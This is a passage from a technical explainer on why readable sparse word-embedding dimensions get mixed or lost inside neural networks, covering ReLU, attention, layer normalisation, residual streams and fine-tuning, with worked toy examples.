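ReLU often makes the hidden vector sparse and non-negative again. If the sums are negative half the time, half the units are zero for any given word, and negative biases raise that share. Clevert, Mayr and colleagues (2015), in *Rectified Factor Networks*, count both properties as advantages of ReLU. Most of what a unit could detect is absent from any one input, and they argue that recording degrees of absence would mostly add noise. They also argue that distinct concepts interfere less in a sparse code.

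That is close to the argument for sparse word embeddings, but it assumes that each unit stands for one concept, which can be false. For example, an invented unit might have weights of 1 for "food", 1 for "law" and 0 for everything else, with a bias of −0.5. "Salmon", with 0.8 on "food", gives 0.3, and "statute", with 0.9 on "law", gives 0.4. "Dog" and "stadium" give zero, as would most of a large vocabulary. The unit's output is sparse and non-negative, but its top words would mix dishes and legal terms.

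Clevert and colleagues' method forces every hidden unit into use, which helps it pick up rare events but also makes some units encode random patterns. They rely on a later step, such as a check by domain experts, to separate the real signals from the spurious ones.

Random mixing can even be useful. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (Dasgupta and Tosh, 2020) studies a scheme modelled on the fruit fly's sense of smell. The fly passes signals from about 50 types of odour receptor to roughly 2,000 cells, each of which receives input from about 5 to 10 types, apparently at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of these cells. In the mathematical version, a random matrix maps a d-dimensional input to m values, then the k largest become 1 and the rest become 0.

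The result is as sparse as the designer wants and never negative, although each unit weights the input dimensions at random. Dasgupta and Tosh proved that a weighted sum of these units can approximate any function of the input that doesn't change too abruptly, if m is large enough. The scheme discards the input's length, since doubling x changes none of the rankings, so they assume all inputs have length 1.

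Each unit responds only to inputs near its own random direction, and the region it covers shrinks as the layer grows. A sufficiently wide layer might therefore have units that each respond to a small group of similar words, which people could perhaps name, but the width required is a problem. The general error bound is proportional to (k/m)^(1/(d−1)), so with k fixed, halving it takes 2^(d−1) times as many units, or more than 500 trillion times as many for the fly's 50 dimensions. Dasgupta and Tosh show that the bound is far better when the inputs fill only a small part of the space, as real inputs usually do, and each unit has its own threshold, much like a ReLU unit with a negative bias.

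### How the activation function makes dimensions interact

Without activation functions, stacked layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. Two layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ and no biases compute W₂W₁x, and the product W₂W₁ has one fixed coefficient for each pair of output and input dimensions. The hidden vector would be dense and hard to read, but the whole network could be read like Templeton's logistic regression. The statement about neural models and coefficients is therefore right about the activation function, but the reason is that the function prevents this reduction to a single matrix, not that it erases zeros.

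In the worked example, "animal" adds −0.54 to unit 4's sum and "pet" adds 0.16, and neither contribution depends on the other. After ReLU, their effects on the unit's output do depend on each other. A word with only the "pet" value gives unit 4 an output of 0.16, a word with only the "animal" value gives 0, and "horse", which has both, also gives 0. If the separate outputs added up, "horse" would give 0.16.

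Tsang and colleagues call this kind of dependence an interaction. Two inputs interact in a function if the function is not a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first input and one that ignores the second. The next table compares each ReLU unit's output for "horse" with the sum of its outputs for the two properties separately.

| Hidden unit | Animal only | Pet only | Sum of the two | Both together | Difference |
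|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.37 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.01 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.16 |

Unit 3 shows no interaction because both of its weights are positive. With non-negative inputs, its sum can't be negative, so ReLU never changes it. Designers can use this property by requiring non-negative weights. With a bias of −0.2, however, even unit 3 would make the two dimensions interact.

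Tsang and colleagues proved that two inputs can interact in the output only if both feed into the same hidden unit. Inputs that share a hidden unit usually do interact, and because weights are generally non-zero, every input feeds into every unit. A single unit with 1,000 non-zero incoming weights allows up to 2^1000 combinations of interacting inputs, about 10^301. The researchers therefore rank the combinations by strength, multiplying the unit's influence on the output by an average of the incoming weights. This average must be zero if any of the weights is zero, and it should respond less to changes in large weights than in small ones. The smallest absolute weight meets these requirements, unlike the arithmetic mean.

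In the worked example, the smallest weights for units 1 to 4 are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so the measure correctly ranks unit 3 last. But it still gives unit 3 a positive strength, because it doesn't account for the inputs never being negative. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same method and also looks only at the first hidden layer, where a unit can create an interaction only if its activation function is non-linear.

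Later layers combine these units again, so the contribution of "pet" to the final output can depend on every other dimension of the word's vector. If the network reads several words at once, the contribution can also depend on the other words.

### Tracing a ReLU network back to its input

The dependence on other dimensions has a simple structure in a ReLU network. Each unit is either on, passing its sum through unchanged, or off, giving zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is an affine map. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, use the term activation pattern for the list of units that are on and off. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region with flat boundaries, and within it the output equals w̃x + b̃. For a network with L hidden layers,

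w̃ = w D_L W_L … D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁,

where W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, w holds the output weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off.

We can see this in the worked example by adding an output that computes h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄ from the four ReLU units. For words with values only on "animal" and "pet", the pattern depends on the ratio of the two values.

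| Pet value ÷ animal value | Units that are on | Coefficient of animal | Coefficient of pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.43 | 1, 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.43 to 1.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| above 2.5 | 2, 3, 4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

"Horse" has a ratio of 0.44, so its output is 1.2 × 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.80. This expresses the output exactly in terms of two readable dimensions, even though no hidden unit has a name. Dimensions at zero contribute nothing, so the sum for an NNSE word would need about 51 terms instead of 1,000. A readable embedding is therefore still useful as input to an opaque network.

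However, the coefficients are valid only within one region. "Pet" lowers the output for "horse", but if "leash" has 0.4 on "pet" and 0 on "animal", "pet" raises the output for "leash". "Horse" is also close to a boundary. If its "pet" value fell from 0.40 to 0.38, unit 2 would switch off and "pet" would no longer affect the output.

*SpecXAI* (2023) obtains the local affine map by differentiating the network at the input, which avoids multiplying the matrices by hand. It finds the extent of a region by changing the input slightly and checking whether the map changes. It describes such networks as "effectively" interpretable when one considers their form for a specific input. Networks with tanh or GELU have no exact regions, so the derivative gives only an approximation near the input.

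A large network can have a vast number of regions. Sudjianto and colleagues built a network with only two inputs and six hidden units, and it had 22 regions. For L layers of k units and d inputs, the number can grow as fast as k^(dL). Far fewer regions contain data, and only those matter in practice. But in networks with many more weights than the data require, some regions contain a single training example, and a formula that applies to one example is little help in understanding the network's general behaviour. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring regions that have similar coefficients.

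Penalising the weights during training also reduces the number of local linear models. In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. It slides 150 filters over the word vectors, keeps each filter's largest response, and passes these 150 numbers to a classifier with 30 ReLU units. Without a penalty, the classifier had 621 local linear models and an accuracy of 90.7%. An L1 penalty with a weight of 0.01 reduced the number of models to 25, and a much stronger penalty left six, with an accuracy of 90.67%. Three of those six applied to just one of the 10,000 test reviews each, so the other three covered the remaining 9,997.

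Each filter's largest response comes from a phrase of one to three words, so Zhao and colleagues could trace a classification back to phrases in the review. This works even if the embedding isn't readable. Also multiplying by the filter's weights would split a phrase's contribution among the dimensions of its words, but that would help a reader only if those dimensions had recognisable themes.

### Whether the sparse vector can still be recovered

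Like the rotated toy embedding, a hidden vector can be unreadable and still contain everything that was in the input. To see how much information is available to later layers, suppose someone knows the weights and the bias and tries to recover x from the layer's output.

Consider first the sums z = Wx + b, before the activation function. If W has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others, then

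x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(z − b),

and recovery is exact for every input, sparse or not. This requires at least as many hidden units as input dimensions. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, point out that a one-to-one activation function such as tanh then leaves the whole layer one-to-one. The same is true of the sigmoid and softplus, but not of GELU, which falls and rises again below zero and so gives some pairs of negative numbers the same output.

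The layer is often narrower than the embedding, with perhaps 300 units for 1,000 dimensions. Infinitely many vectors then give the same sums, but usually only one of them is sparse. Suppose two vectors with at most k non-zero values each gave the same sums. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero values, and W would map it to zero. If every set of 2k columns of W is linearly independent, this can happen only when the two vectors are the same.

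The matrix in the worked example has four rows and six columns. If the four unspecified columns are random, any four of the six are almost certainly linearly independent, and the condition holds for k = 2. The four sums 0.37, 0.01, 0.22 and −0.38 therefore fit only one vector with at most two non-zero values, the one for "horse". Trying all 15 pairs of columns would find it.

There are more than 10^85 ways to choose 51 active dimensions out of 1,000, far too many to try. The usual method, called basis pursuit, looks for the vector that fits the sums and has the smallest total of absolute values. It is guaranteed to find the sparse vector if W roughly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (Khodak, 2018) gives the number of rows a random matrix needs for this as a constant times k log(N/k), where k is the number of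 active dimensions and N is the number of columns. With k = 51 and N = 1,000, k log(N/k) is about 150, but the formula does not specify the constant.

A vector is easier to recover if it is known to be non-negative. Khodak gives the exact condition for recovering a non-negative x whose non-zero entries are in a set of positions S. If another non-negative vector x + v gives the same sums, then Wv = 0, and v can't be negative outside S, because x is zero there. Basis pursuit recovers x if and only if the entries of every such non-zero v add up to more than zero, because every other candidate then has a larger total than x.

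Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) tested recovery on texts, where the mathematics is the same, in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*. The word counts for a review form a sparse non-negative vector with one position for each word in the vocabulary. Adding up the embeddings of the review's words is the same as multiplying this vector by a matrix whose columns are the word embeddings. The researchers used basis pursuit to recover the words of film reviews from these sums. Embeddings trained on Amazon reviews needed only half as many dimensions as random vectors for nearly perfect recovery.

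This was a surprise, because trained embeddings place similar words close together, which should make them harder to tell apart in a sum. Khodak, one of Arora's co-authors, suggests that it helps when words that often occur together lie close to each other and far from the rest of the vocabulary. In line with this, the trained embeddings did worse than random vectors on sets of words picked at random. *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors* (2018) also found that the number of recoverable words depends heavily on where they lie. It reports recovering about 20 words from a sum in the general case and more than 90 in a test with tightly clustered words, with the same vocabulary size and number of dimensions. The choice of recovery algorithm can also matter. *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (2019) uses the same task to compare algorithms, and Khodak reports that greedy methods, which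 pick one word at a time, sometimes work poorly with trained embeddings.

In a network's first layer, the columns of W take the place of the word vectors, with one column for each readable dimension. Training fits these columns to a particular task, so the good results with word embeddings may not carry over to them.

ReLU then discards part of what the sums contained, because an inactive unit shows only that its sum was zero or less. Haider, Ehler and Balazs (2024), in *Injectivity of ReLU layers*, treat such units as missing rows of the matrix. If the inputs form a convex set and the remaining rows span the whole input space for every input, the layer loses no information about the input. The input can then be computed from the active units with a linear formula, which differs for each set of active units. *Injectivity capacity of ReLU gates* (2024) contrasts this with units that output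 only a sign, which do not allow exact reconstruction.

Puthawala and colleagues proved that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many units as inputs to keep inputs of any sign distinct, which would mean 2,000 units for a 1,000-dimensional embedding. Exactly twice as many can suffice if every row of the weight matrix is paired with one pointing in the opposite direction, so that one unit in each pair is active whenever the other is inactive. Layers with random weights need somewhere between 3.4 and 10.5 times as many units as inputs. Non-negative inputs need fewer units, since the identity matrix followed by ReLU preserves every non-negative vector with only as many units as inputs.

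A sparse input can be recovered even when the active rows don't span the whole space, but those rows must meet the conditions for sparse recovery almost by themselves, because the inactive units provide little information. In the worked example, ReLU leaves three active units for "horse". Any four columns with three entries each are linearly dependent, so recovery is no longer guaranteed for vectors with two non-zero values, although most such vectors would still be distinguishable. A layer of 300 units with half of them off has about 150 active rows. The estimated number of rows needed for an NNSE word is also about 150, before multiplying by the unknown constant, so recovery may well fail.

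A more negative bias switches units off for more words, which makes the hidden vector sparser but leaves fewer rows to recover the input from. Haider and colleagues give methods for estimating how negative a layer's biases can be before the layer loses information.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, so the layer is one-to-one whenever W has full column rank. In principle, the input can then be recovered exactly, but Puthawala and colleagues warn that recovery may be unstable when the multiplier is close to zero. With a multiplier of 0.01, recovering a negative sum means dividing by 0.01, so a rounding error of 0.001 in the output becomes an error of 0.1 in the sum.

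## What pooling, position vectors, normalisation and attention do

A review classifier or language model processes many words at once, so it needs steps that combine word vectors, record word order and keep the numbers in a workable range. Several of these steps come before or run alongside the first dense weight matrix, and some remove the embeddings' sparsity or non-negativity on their own.

### Averaging the words of a sentence

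The simplest way to turn a sentence of L words into one vector is average pooling:

z = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_L) / L.

The average of dog, salmon and stadium in the toy embedding is (0.20, 0.47, 0.27, 0.27, 0.20, 0). It has no negative values, because an average of non-negative numbers can't be negative. The dimensions also keep their meanings, since 0.47 is the average "animal" value of the three words. But five of the six values are non-zero, compared with two for each word, because the average is zero only where all three words are zero.

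Suppose each dimension is active for a word with probability p, independently of the other words. A dimension then stays at zero across a sentence of L words with probability (1 − p)^L, so the expected density of the pooled vector is 1 − (1 − p)^L.

| Density of one word | 5 words | 20 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% (NNSE, 1,000 dimensions) | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99.9% |
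| 15% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Real sentences have a lower density because their words share topics and activate many of the same dimensions. Suppose each word has 150 active dimensions out of 1,000, with 100 of them in a pool of 200 that belong to the sentence's topic and 50 spread over the other 800. Twenty words then activate practically the whole pool but only about 580 of the other dimensions, for a density of 78% instead of 96%. Repeated words also lower the density, as do dimensions that are active for much of the vocabulary, because activating the same dimension again doesn't increase the number of active dimensions.

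A dense average is still readable when it is the input to a linear classifier. If the classifier has weights w, its score is w·z = (w·v₁ + … + w·v_L)/L, which splits exactly into a contribution from each word and each dimension. Subramanian and colleagues used averages of SPINE vectors as input to logistic regression and two other kinds of classifier, though they report no densities for the averages. The list of contributions gets long, because the average of the NNSE vectors in a 20-word sentence would have up to 650 non-zero values. Many of these would be tiny, and some would come from senses that the sentence doesn't use. For example, a recipe containing "mint" would have a small value on SINr's dimension of guitar brands.

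Averaging loses information, mainly the order of the words. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Baseline Needs More Love*, point out that "not really good" and "really not good" differ in strength, yet their averages are identical. In their tests, losing word order hurt sentiment classification much more than topic classification. Average pooling sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic with 73.1% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for an LSTM and 73.4% for a 29-layer network. On detailed Yelp ratings, it reached 60.7%, compared with 64.3% for the 29-layer network.

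Shen and colleagues also proposed max pooling, which takes the largest value on each dimension instead of the average. For the three toy words that gives (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0). With non-negative vectors, the zeros are in the same places as in the average, so max pooling is no sparser. But each value is taken unchanged from a single word, which makes it easier to trace. Max pooling also depends on the axes. Averaging rotated word vectors gives the same result as rotating their average, but this doesn't hold for the maximum. This may be one reason Shen and colleagues could find dimensions with a common topic in their trained embeddings, such as one whose top words include fossil, zoos, farming, volcanic and ecosystem. They show seven such dimensions, chosen and labelled by hand, which is much weaker evidence than an intrusion test.

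Word vectors can also be fitted in advance to the step that combines them. *A Compositional and Interpretable Semantic Space* (Fyshe, Wehbe and colleagues, 2015) introduced CNNSE, which adapts word and phrase vectors to the way words combine into phrases.

### The gates of an LSTM

A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a hidden vector after each one. An LSTM keeps two vectors, a memory c and an output h. For each new word vector x it computes

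- three gates, f, i and o, each equal to sigmoid(Wx + Uh + b) with its own W, U and b
- a candidate update, g = tanh(Wx + Uh + b), again with its own weights
- the new memory, c′ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ g
- the new output, h′ = o ⊙ tanh(c′).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors position by position. The gates set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the update to add and how much of the result to pass on.

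Multiplying a readable vector by a gate keeps it readable, because gate values lie between 0 and 1 and so leave zeros at zero, keep every sign and don't mix dimensions. The matrices inside the gates and the candidate make it unreadable. They act like an ordinary dense layer, and neither the sigmoid nor tanh brings the zeros back. The memory is therefore dense and signed after the first word. From the second word on, the matrix U also mixes the hidden units with one another. An LSTM can avoid this only if its builder restricts the matrices so that each feature keeps a separate channel.

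Sentence vectors from recurrent networks need their own sparsity constraint to be readable. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild sentences using GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They rated each dimension by how similar its ten most strongly activating sentences were. On image captions, random pairs of sentences scored −3.12 and the ordinary dense vectors −3.00, so the dense dimensions were barely more coherent than chance. Converting the dense vectors to sparse codes after training raised the score to −2.86.

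Trifonov and colleagues also built sparsity into the network, for example by passing only the 15 largest values to the part that rebuilds the sentence. One of the resulting dimensions grouped captions about people, cats and objects lying on something, but others had no recognisable theme. The constraint reduced accuracy somewhat. The network could rebuild "two cars" as "two buses", and the sparse vectors often did worse on classification tasks. The network's input word vectors were dense, so the experiment doesn't test how much of a sparse input a GRU would preserve.

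### Words and word pieces

Most current language models are transformers, which process all positions in a text in parallel. They usually split text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A model might split "salmon" into "sal" and "mon", but a sparse word embedding has a row for "salmon" and none for either piece.

It is hard to give the pieces readable vectors because a piece has no stable meaning. "Sal" also begins salt, salary and salute. Averaging the vectors of all the words that contain a piece can produce a dense vector. By the same density formula, averaging fifty unrelated words at NNSE's density of 5.1% would give a density of about 93%, with no clear theme. Training can give the pieces useful vectors, but then the readable embedding is no longer the model's input.

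The alternative is to keep whole words as tokens, but then words outside the vocabulary have no vector. SPINE's vectors covered 17,000 words. In a task on three-word noun phrases, Subramanian and colleagues gave each missing word a vector of zeros, which is as sparse as possible but makes all the missing words identical.

### Position vectors

Without extra help, a transformer can't tell one word order from another. The original remedy was to add a position vector to each token's embedding. *Navigating the Landscape of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula for the even dimensions,

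PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)),

where pos is the token's position and d the length of the vector. The odd dimensions use the cosine of the same angle.

With six dimensions, and counting positions from 0, the vector for position 3 is (0.14, −0.99, 0.14, 0.99, 0.01, 1.00). If "horse", whose vector is (0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.4, 0), stands in that position, the sum is

(0.14, −0.09, 0.14, 0.99, 0.41, 1.00).

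No zeros remain, one value is negative, and "horse" scores highest on "law".

At any one position, adding the position vector is like adding a bias, so the dimensions stay readable. But if words from different positions are ranked on a dimension, the ranking partly reflects where they stood in their sentences. For example, "stadium" in position 0, where the cosines are all 1, has an "animal" value of 1.00, while "horse" in position 3 has a value of −0.09.

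In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) studied BERT, a trained transformer whose input is the sum of a token vector, a position vector and a segment vector. Dimension 557 held the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors they collected from BERT's layers, regardless of the word. The position vector for the first position also has its lowest value on dimension 557, but the token vectors show no such pattern. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, has two such dimensions.

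To test whether the extreme dimensions were linked to position vectors, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without them. The extreme dimensions appeared only in the model with position vectors. But the model without position vectors was far worse at predicting words, with a perplexity of 354.0 compared with 4.3 (lower is better).

Many newer models encode position without adding anything to the embedding. In attention, the step that moves information between tokens, a model computes a query and a key for each token and uses their inner product to decide how much weight one token gives another. Rotary position encoding rotates the queries and keys. As *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, it pairs each value in one half of the vector with a value in the other half and rotates each pair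 by an angle that depends on the position. If R_m is the rotation for position m, then

(R_m q)ᵀ(R_n k) = qᵀR_{n−m}k,

so the inner product depends on the distance between the tokens but not on where they stand in the text.

Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys, which have already been computed with dense matrices. The formulas in *Translution* (2025) show that it doesn't change the token's own vector or the values, the vectors that carry content from one token to another. It therefore leaves the embedding's zeros, signs and the meaning of its dimensions intact. Simplified accounts sometimes describe the method as rotating each word's representation, which would make a readable embedding unreadable.

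### Layer normalisation

Normalisation keeps the values in a vector from growing or shrinking as they pass through many layers. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, subtract the vector's mean μ from every value and divide by its standard deviation σ. As *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) writes it out, the full operation is

LN(a) = g ⊙ (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b,

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the gains g and biases b, one of each per dimension. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean was unnecessary. Their version, RMSNorm, only divides by the root mean square of the values and multiplies by the gains.

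For "horse", the mean is 0.217, the standard deviation is 0.339 and the root mean square is 0.402. The table shows the results for "horse", "dog" and "wolf", with gains of 1 and no biases. "Wolf" has 0.8 on "animal" and zero elsewhere.

| | animal | pet | other four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse, original | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| horse, layer normalisation | 2.02 | 0.54 | −0.64 |
| horse, RMSNorm | 2.24 | 0.99 | 0 |
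| dog, original | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| dog, layer normalisation | 1.69 | 1.09 | −0.70 |
| dog, RMSNorm | 1.96 | 1.47 | 0 |
| wolf, original | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| wolf, layer normalisation | 2.24 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| wolf, RMSNorm | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |

Layer normalisation turns every zero into a negative number, while RMSNorm keeps both the zeros and the signs. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean, which is the same as multiplying by a matrix with no zeros. For a vector of six values, the matrix has 5/6 on the diagonal and −1/6 everywhere else. The shift is smaller for longer, sparser vectors. If 51 of 1,000 values are active and equal, layer normalisation changes the inactive ones to −0.23 and the active ones to 4.3.

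After either method, a value describes how large a part a theme plays in the word's vector rather than how strongly the word belongs to the theme. "Horse" had the highest "animal" value of the three words, but "wolf" overtakes it because "wolf" has no other active dimension. A word with 0.1 on "animal" and nothing else would get the same result as "wolf". The top words on the "animal" dimension would probably still be animals, but in a different order. If all the vectors start with the same length, RMSNorm multiplies them all by the same number and the order doesn't change.

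Either normalisation method removes only information about the overall size of a sparse non-negative vector. After layer normalisation, the inactive dimensions share the lowest value, and subtracting that value from every dimension restores the zeros.

The gains and biases act on each dimension separately. A gain leaves zeros at zero, though a negative gain flips signs. A bias adds the same constant to a dimension for every word, so it cannot undo the subtraction of the mean, which leaves the inactive dimensions at a different value for each word (−0.64 for "horse", −0.70 for "dog" and −0.45 for "wolf"). Zhang and Sennrich also consider a general form of RMSNorm with a bias, which would make the zeros non-zero.

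Gains can also make a dimension stand out for every token. In BERT, dimension 557 has the largest gain in the first normalisation step of each of the first three layers. Luo and colleagues suspect that these gains spread the extreme value from the first position to all the others, because the same gains apply to every token.

Models seem to perform about as well without the mean subtraction and, in most cases, without the gains and biases. On English–German translation, Zhang and Sennrich's recurrent network scored 22.4 and 23.7 on two test sets with RMSNorm, against 22.6 and 23.6 with layer normalisation, and RMSNorm was faster. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) reports that dropping the gains and biases did not hurt performance on six of eight datasets. A designer who wants to keep the zeros can therefore use bias-free RMSNorm with little loss in performance.

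A model that uses RMSNorm can still subtract the mean elsewhere. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) works out when RMSNorm can replace layer normalisation without changing any prediction, for instance by building the subtraction into the weights of the preceding linear layer. Building it into the embedding itself would introduce negative values, since the only non-negative vector with a mean of zero is the zero vector.

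### Attention

A transformer layer usually contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what one head does in three steps:

1. It multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. For each token i, it adds up the values using the attention weights, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ.
3. It multiplies the result by an output matrix, hᵢ = W_O rᵢ.

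The weights Aᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1 for each token i. All the steps are linear once the weights are set, so mixing the tokens first and multiplying by both matrices afterwards gives the same result:

hᵢ = W_O W_V (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼxⱼ).

The sum in brackets is a weighted average of word vectors, so it has the same effect as average pooling. With a weight of 0.7 on "horse" and 0.3 on "stadium", it is (0.18, 0.63, 0, 0.24, 0.28, 0), which is non-negative and readable. The standard softmax function gives every token a weight above zero, except those the model masks, so every visible word adds at least a small amount to the average in each of its active dimensions.

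Attention then multiplies the readable average by the dense matrix W_O W_V, so the result is no longer sparse or non-negative, and its coordinates mix the themes. The matrix also usually limits a single head to passing on only part of a word's vector, because a head often works with only 64 or 128 values per token, which is probably too few to recover an NNSE word from.

The attention weights are easier to relate to the embedding, at least in the first layer. Without rotary encoding or normalisation, the score that sets the weight between tokens i and j is xᵢᵀMxⱼ, where M = W_QᵀW_K is the product of the query and key matrices. This score is a sum over pairs of dimensions, so one term might measure how strongly "animal" in one word raises the attention to "food" in another. Two NNSE words with 51 active dimensions each have 2,601 such terms. That is too many to read in full, but a person could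 inspect the largest.

### The residual connection

A transformer adds the output of each attention step or dense layer to the vector it started from. After n such steps, a token's vector is

xₙ = x₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ,

where x₀ is the original embedding and each u is an update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream.

The sum still contains the readable vector but soon obscures it. If the first update for "horse" is (0.05, −0.30, 0.10, −0.02, 0.20, −0.10), the new vector is (0.05, 0.60, 0.10, −0.02, 0.60, −0.10). The zeros are gone, two values are negative, and "horse" now has the same value for pet as for animal. Someone who has recorded the updates can subtract them to recover the original, but the next layer receives only the sum. How long the old themes remain visible depends on the size of the updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found hints that some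 parts of a model erase the output of earlier parts by adding its negative.

One path through the network, directly from x₀ to the output, remains readable. An output matrix W_U turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Apart from a last normalisation, the scores are W_U x₀ + W_U u₁ + … + W_U uₙ. In the W_U x₀ term, each readable dimension has a fixed coefficient for each next token. Alone, this term can capture only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

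The addition works only if the embedding is as long as the residual stream. BERT-base uses 768 values per token, so a matrix would first have to shorten a 1,000-dimensional sparse embedding, and the stream would never contain the readable vector.

Nothing else in a transformer ties the residual stream to particular axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a 200-million-parameter model whose RMSNorm uses the same gain for every dimension. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. This changed the test loss far less than training with a different random seed does. They also trained models with a different random rotation before or after every layer's access to the stream, and these performed as well as the original.

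Even so, the trained axes weren't entirely arbitrary. In a typical layer of the original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions reached extreme values, and removing the axis-dependent parts of layer normalisation didn't get rid of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the adjustment of each weight separately. A forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports their explanation with a 12-million-parameter model in which the special axes did not appear when plain gradient descent replaced Adam. This could fit with the findings on BERT and RoBERTa if position supplies the large signal and Adam concentrates it on a few axes. Either way, the dimensions that stand out needn't relate to the meanings of words.

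## Why training does not keep or restore the readable dimensions

Training sets every weight in a network and often adjusts the embedding too, so it could preserve readable dimensions, or even separate them again after a dense layer had mixed them, if they improved the predictions. In an ordinary network they don't, because countless unreadable embeddings lead to exactly the same predictions.

### The same loss for every choice of axes

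Let E be the embedding matrix, with one column per word, and W the weights of the first layer. As in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, multiplying E by an invertible matrix R changes no prediction if the weights undo it:

(WR⁻¹)(RE) = WE.

With 1,000 dimensions, R has a million entries, and almost every choice of entries gives a dense embedding with negative values and dimensions that can't be named. The task loss is the same for every choice, so it does not steer training towards the readable version.

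Other parts of a network can narrow the choice of matrices. If weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, applies to both W and E, it rules out matrices that stretch the vectors but still allows every rotation. Max pooling applied directly to the word vectors rules out most rotations. The loss then depends on the axes, but not on whether people can name them.

### One step of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training the embedding together with the network above it. Let x be a word's vector, z = Wx + b the first layer's sums, and δ the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which backpropagation delivers from the layers above. By the chain rule, the gradient for the word's vector is

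∂L/∂x = Wᵀδ.

The gradient's entry for dimension j is w₁ⱼδ₁ + w₂ⱼδ₂ + …, which doesn't involve xⱼ, so a dimension on which the word has a zero gets a gradient like any other. The entry is exactly zero only if column j of W is orthogonal to δ, which practically never happens with dense weights unless δ itself is zero.

The "horse" example can show one step. It had weight columns for "animal" and "pet", and its ReLU network computed h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃ + 2h₄ = 0.80. Let the other columns be (0.3, 0.1, −0.4, 0.2) for "place", (−0.1, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2) for "food", (0.6, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3) for "sport" and (−0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) for "law". If the correct output is 1.8 and the loss is half the squared error, δ is (−1, 1, −2, 0), with a zero for unit 4 because that unit is off. The gradient Wᵀδ is

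(0.6, −1.2, −0.1, −1.0, 0.7, 0.5),

and a step of size 0.1 against it changes "horse" from (0, 0.9, 0, 0, 0.4, 0) to

(−0.06, 1.02, 0.01, 0.10, 0.33, −0.05).

The output rises to 1.03, and all four zeros change. Two become negative, as expected if positive and negative weights are equally common. In an NNSE vector with 949 zeros, one step would push about 475 values below zero.

The themes are still readable after this step, since "animal" has by far the largest value and a reader could ignore everything below 0.15. Longer training does more damage. In a linear sentiment classifier with weights w, for example, the gradient for every word is a multiple of w. If w stays fixed, all the word vectors move parallel to w, and words from favourable reviews gain on every dimension with a positive weight. "Delicious" could rise on the "animal" dimension merely because that dimension happens to have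 a positive weight.

Training also changes some words' embeddings more than others. A word gets no gradient from a batch of training texts it doesn't appear in, so rare words keep their zeros longest under plain gradient descent. A single column can then hold original values for some words and heavily adjusted values for others.

### Freezing, penalising and projecting

Freezing the embedding prevents all of this. It also fixes R if the rows of E are linearly independent, because then only one W gives a particular product WE. The column of W for "food" then shows how that theme feeds into each hidden unit. But freezing doesn't make the hidden units readable, and the network can't adapt a word's vector to the task, so it will always treat two words with the same vector identically.

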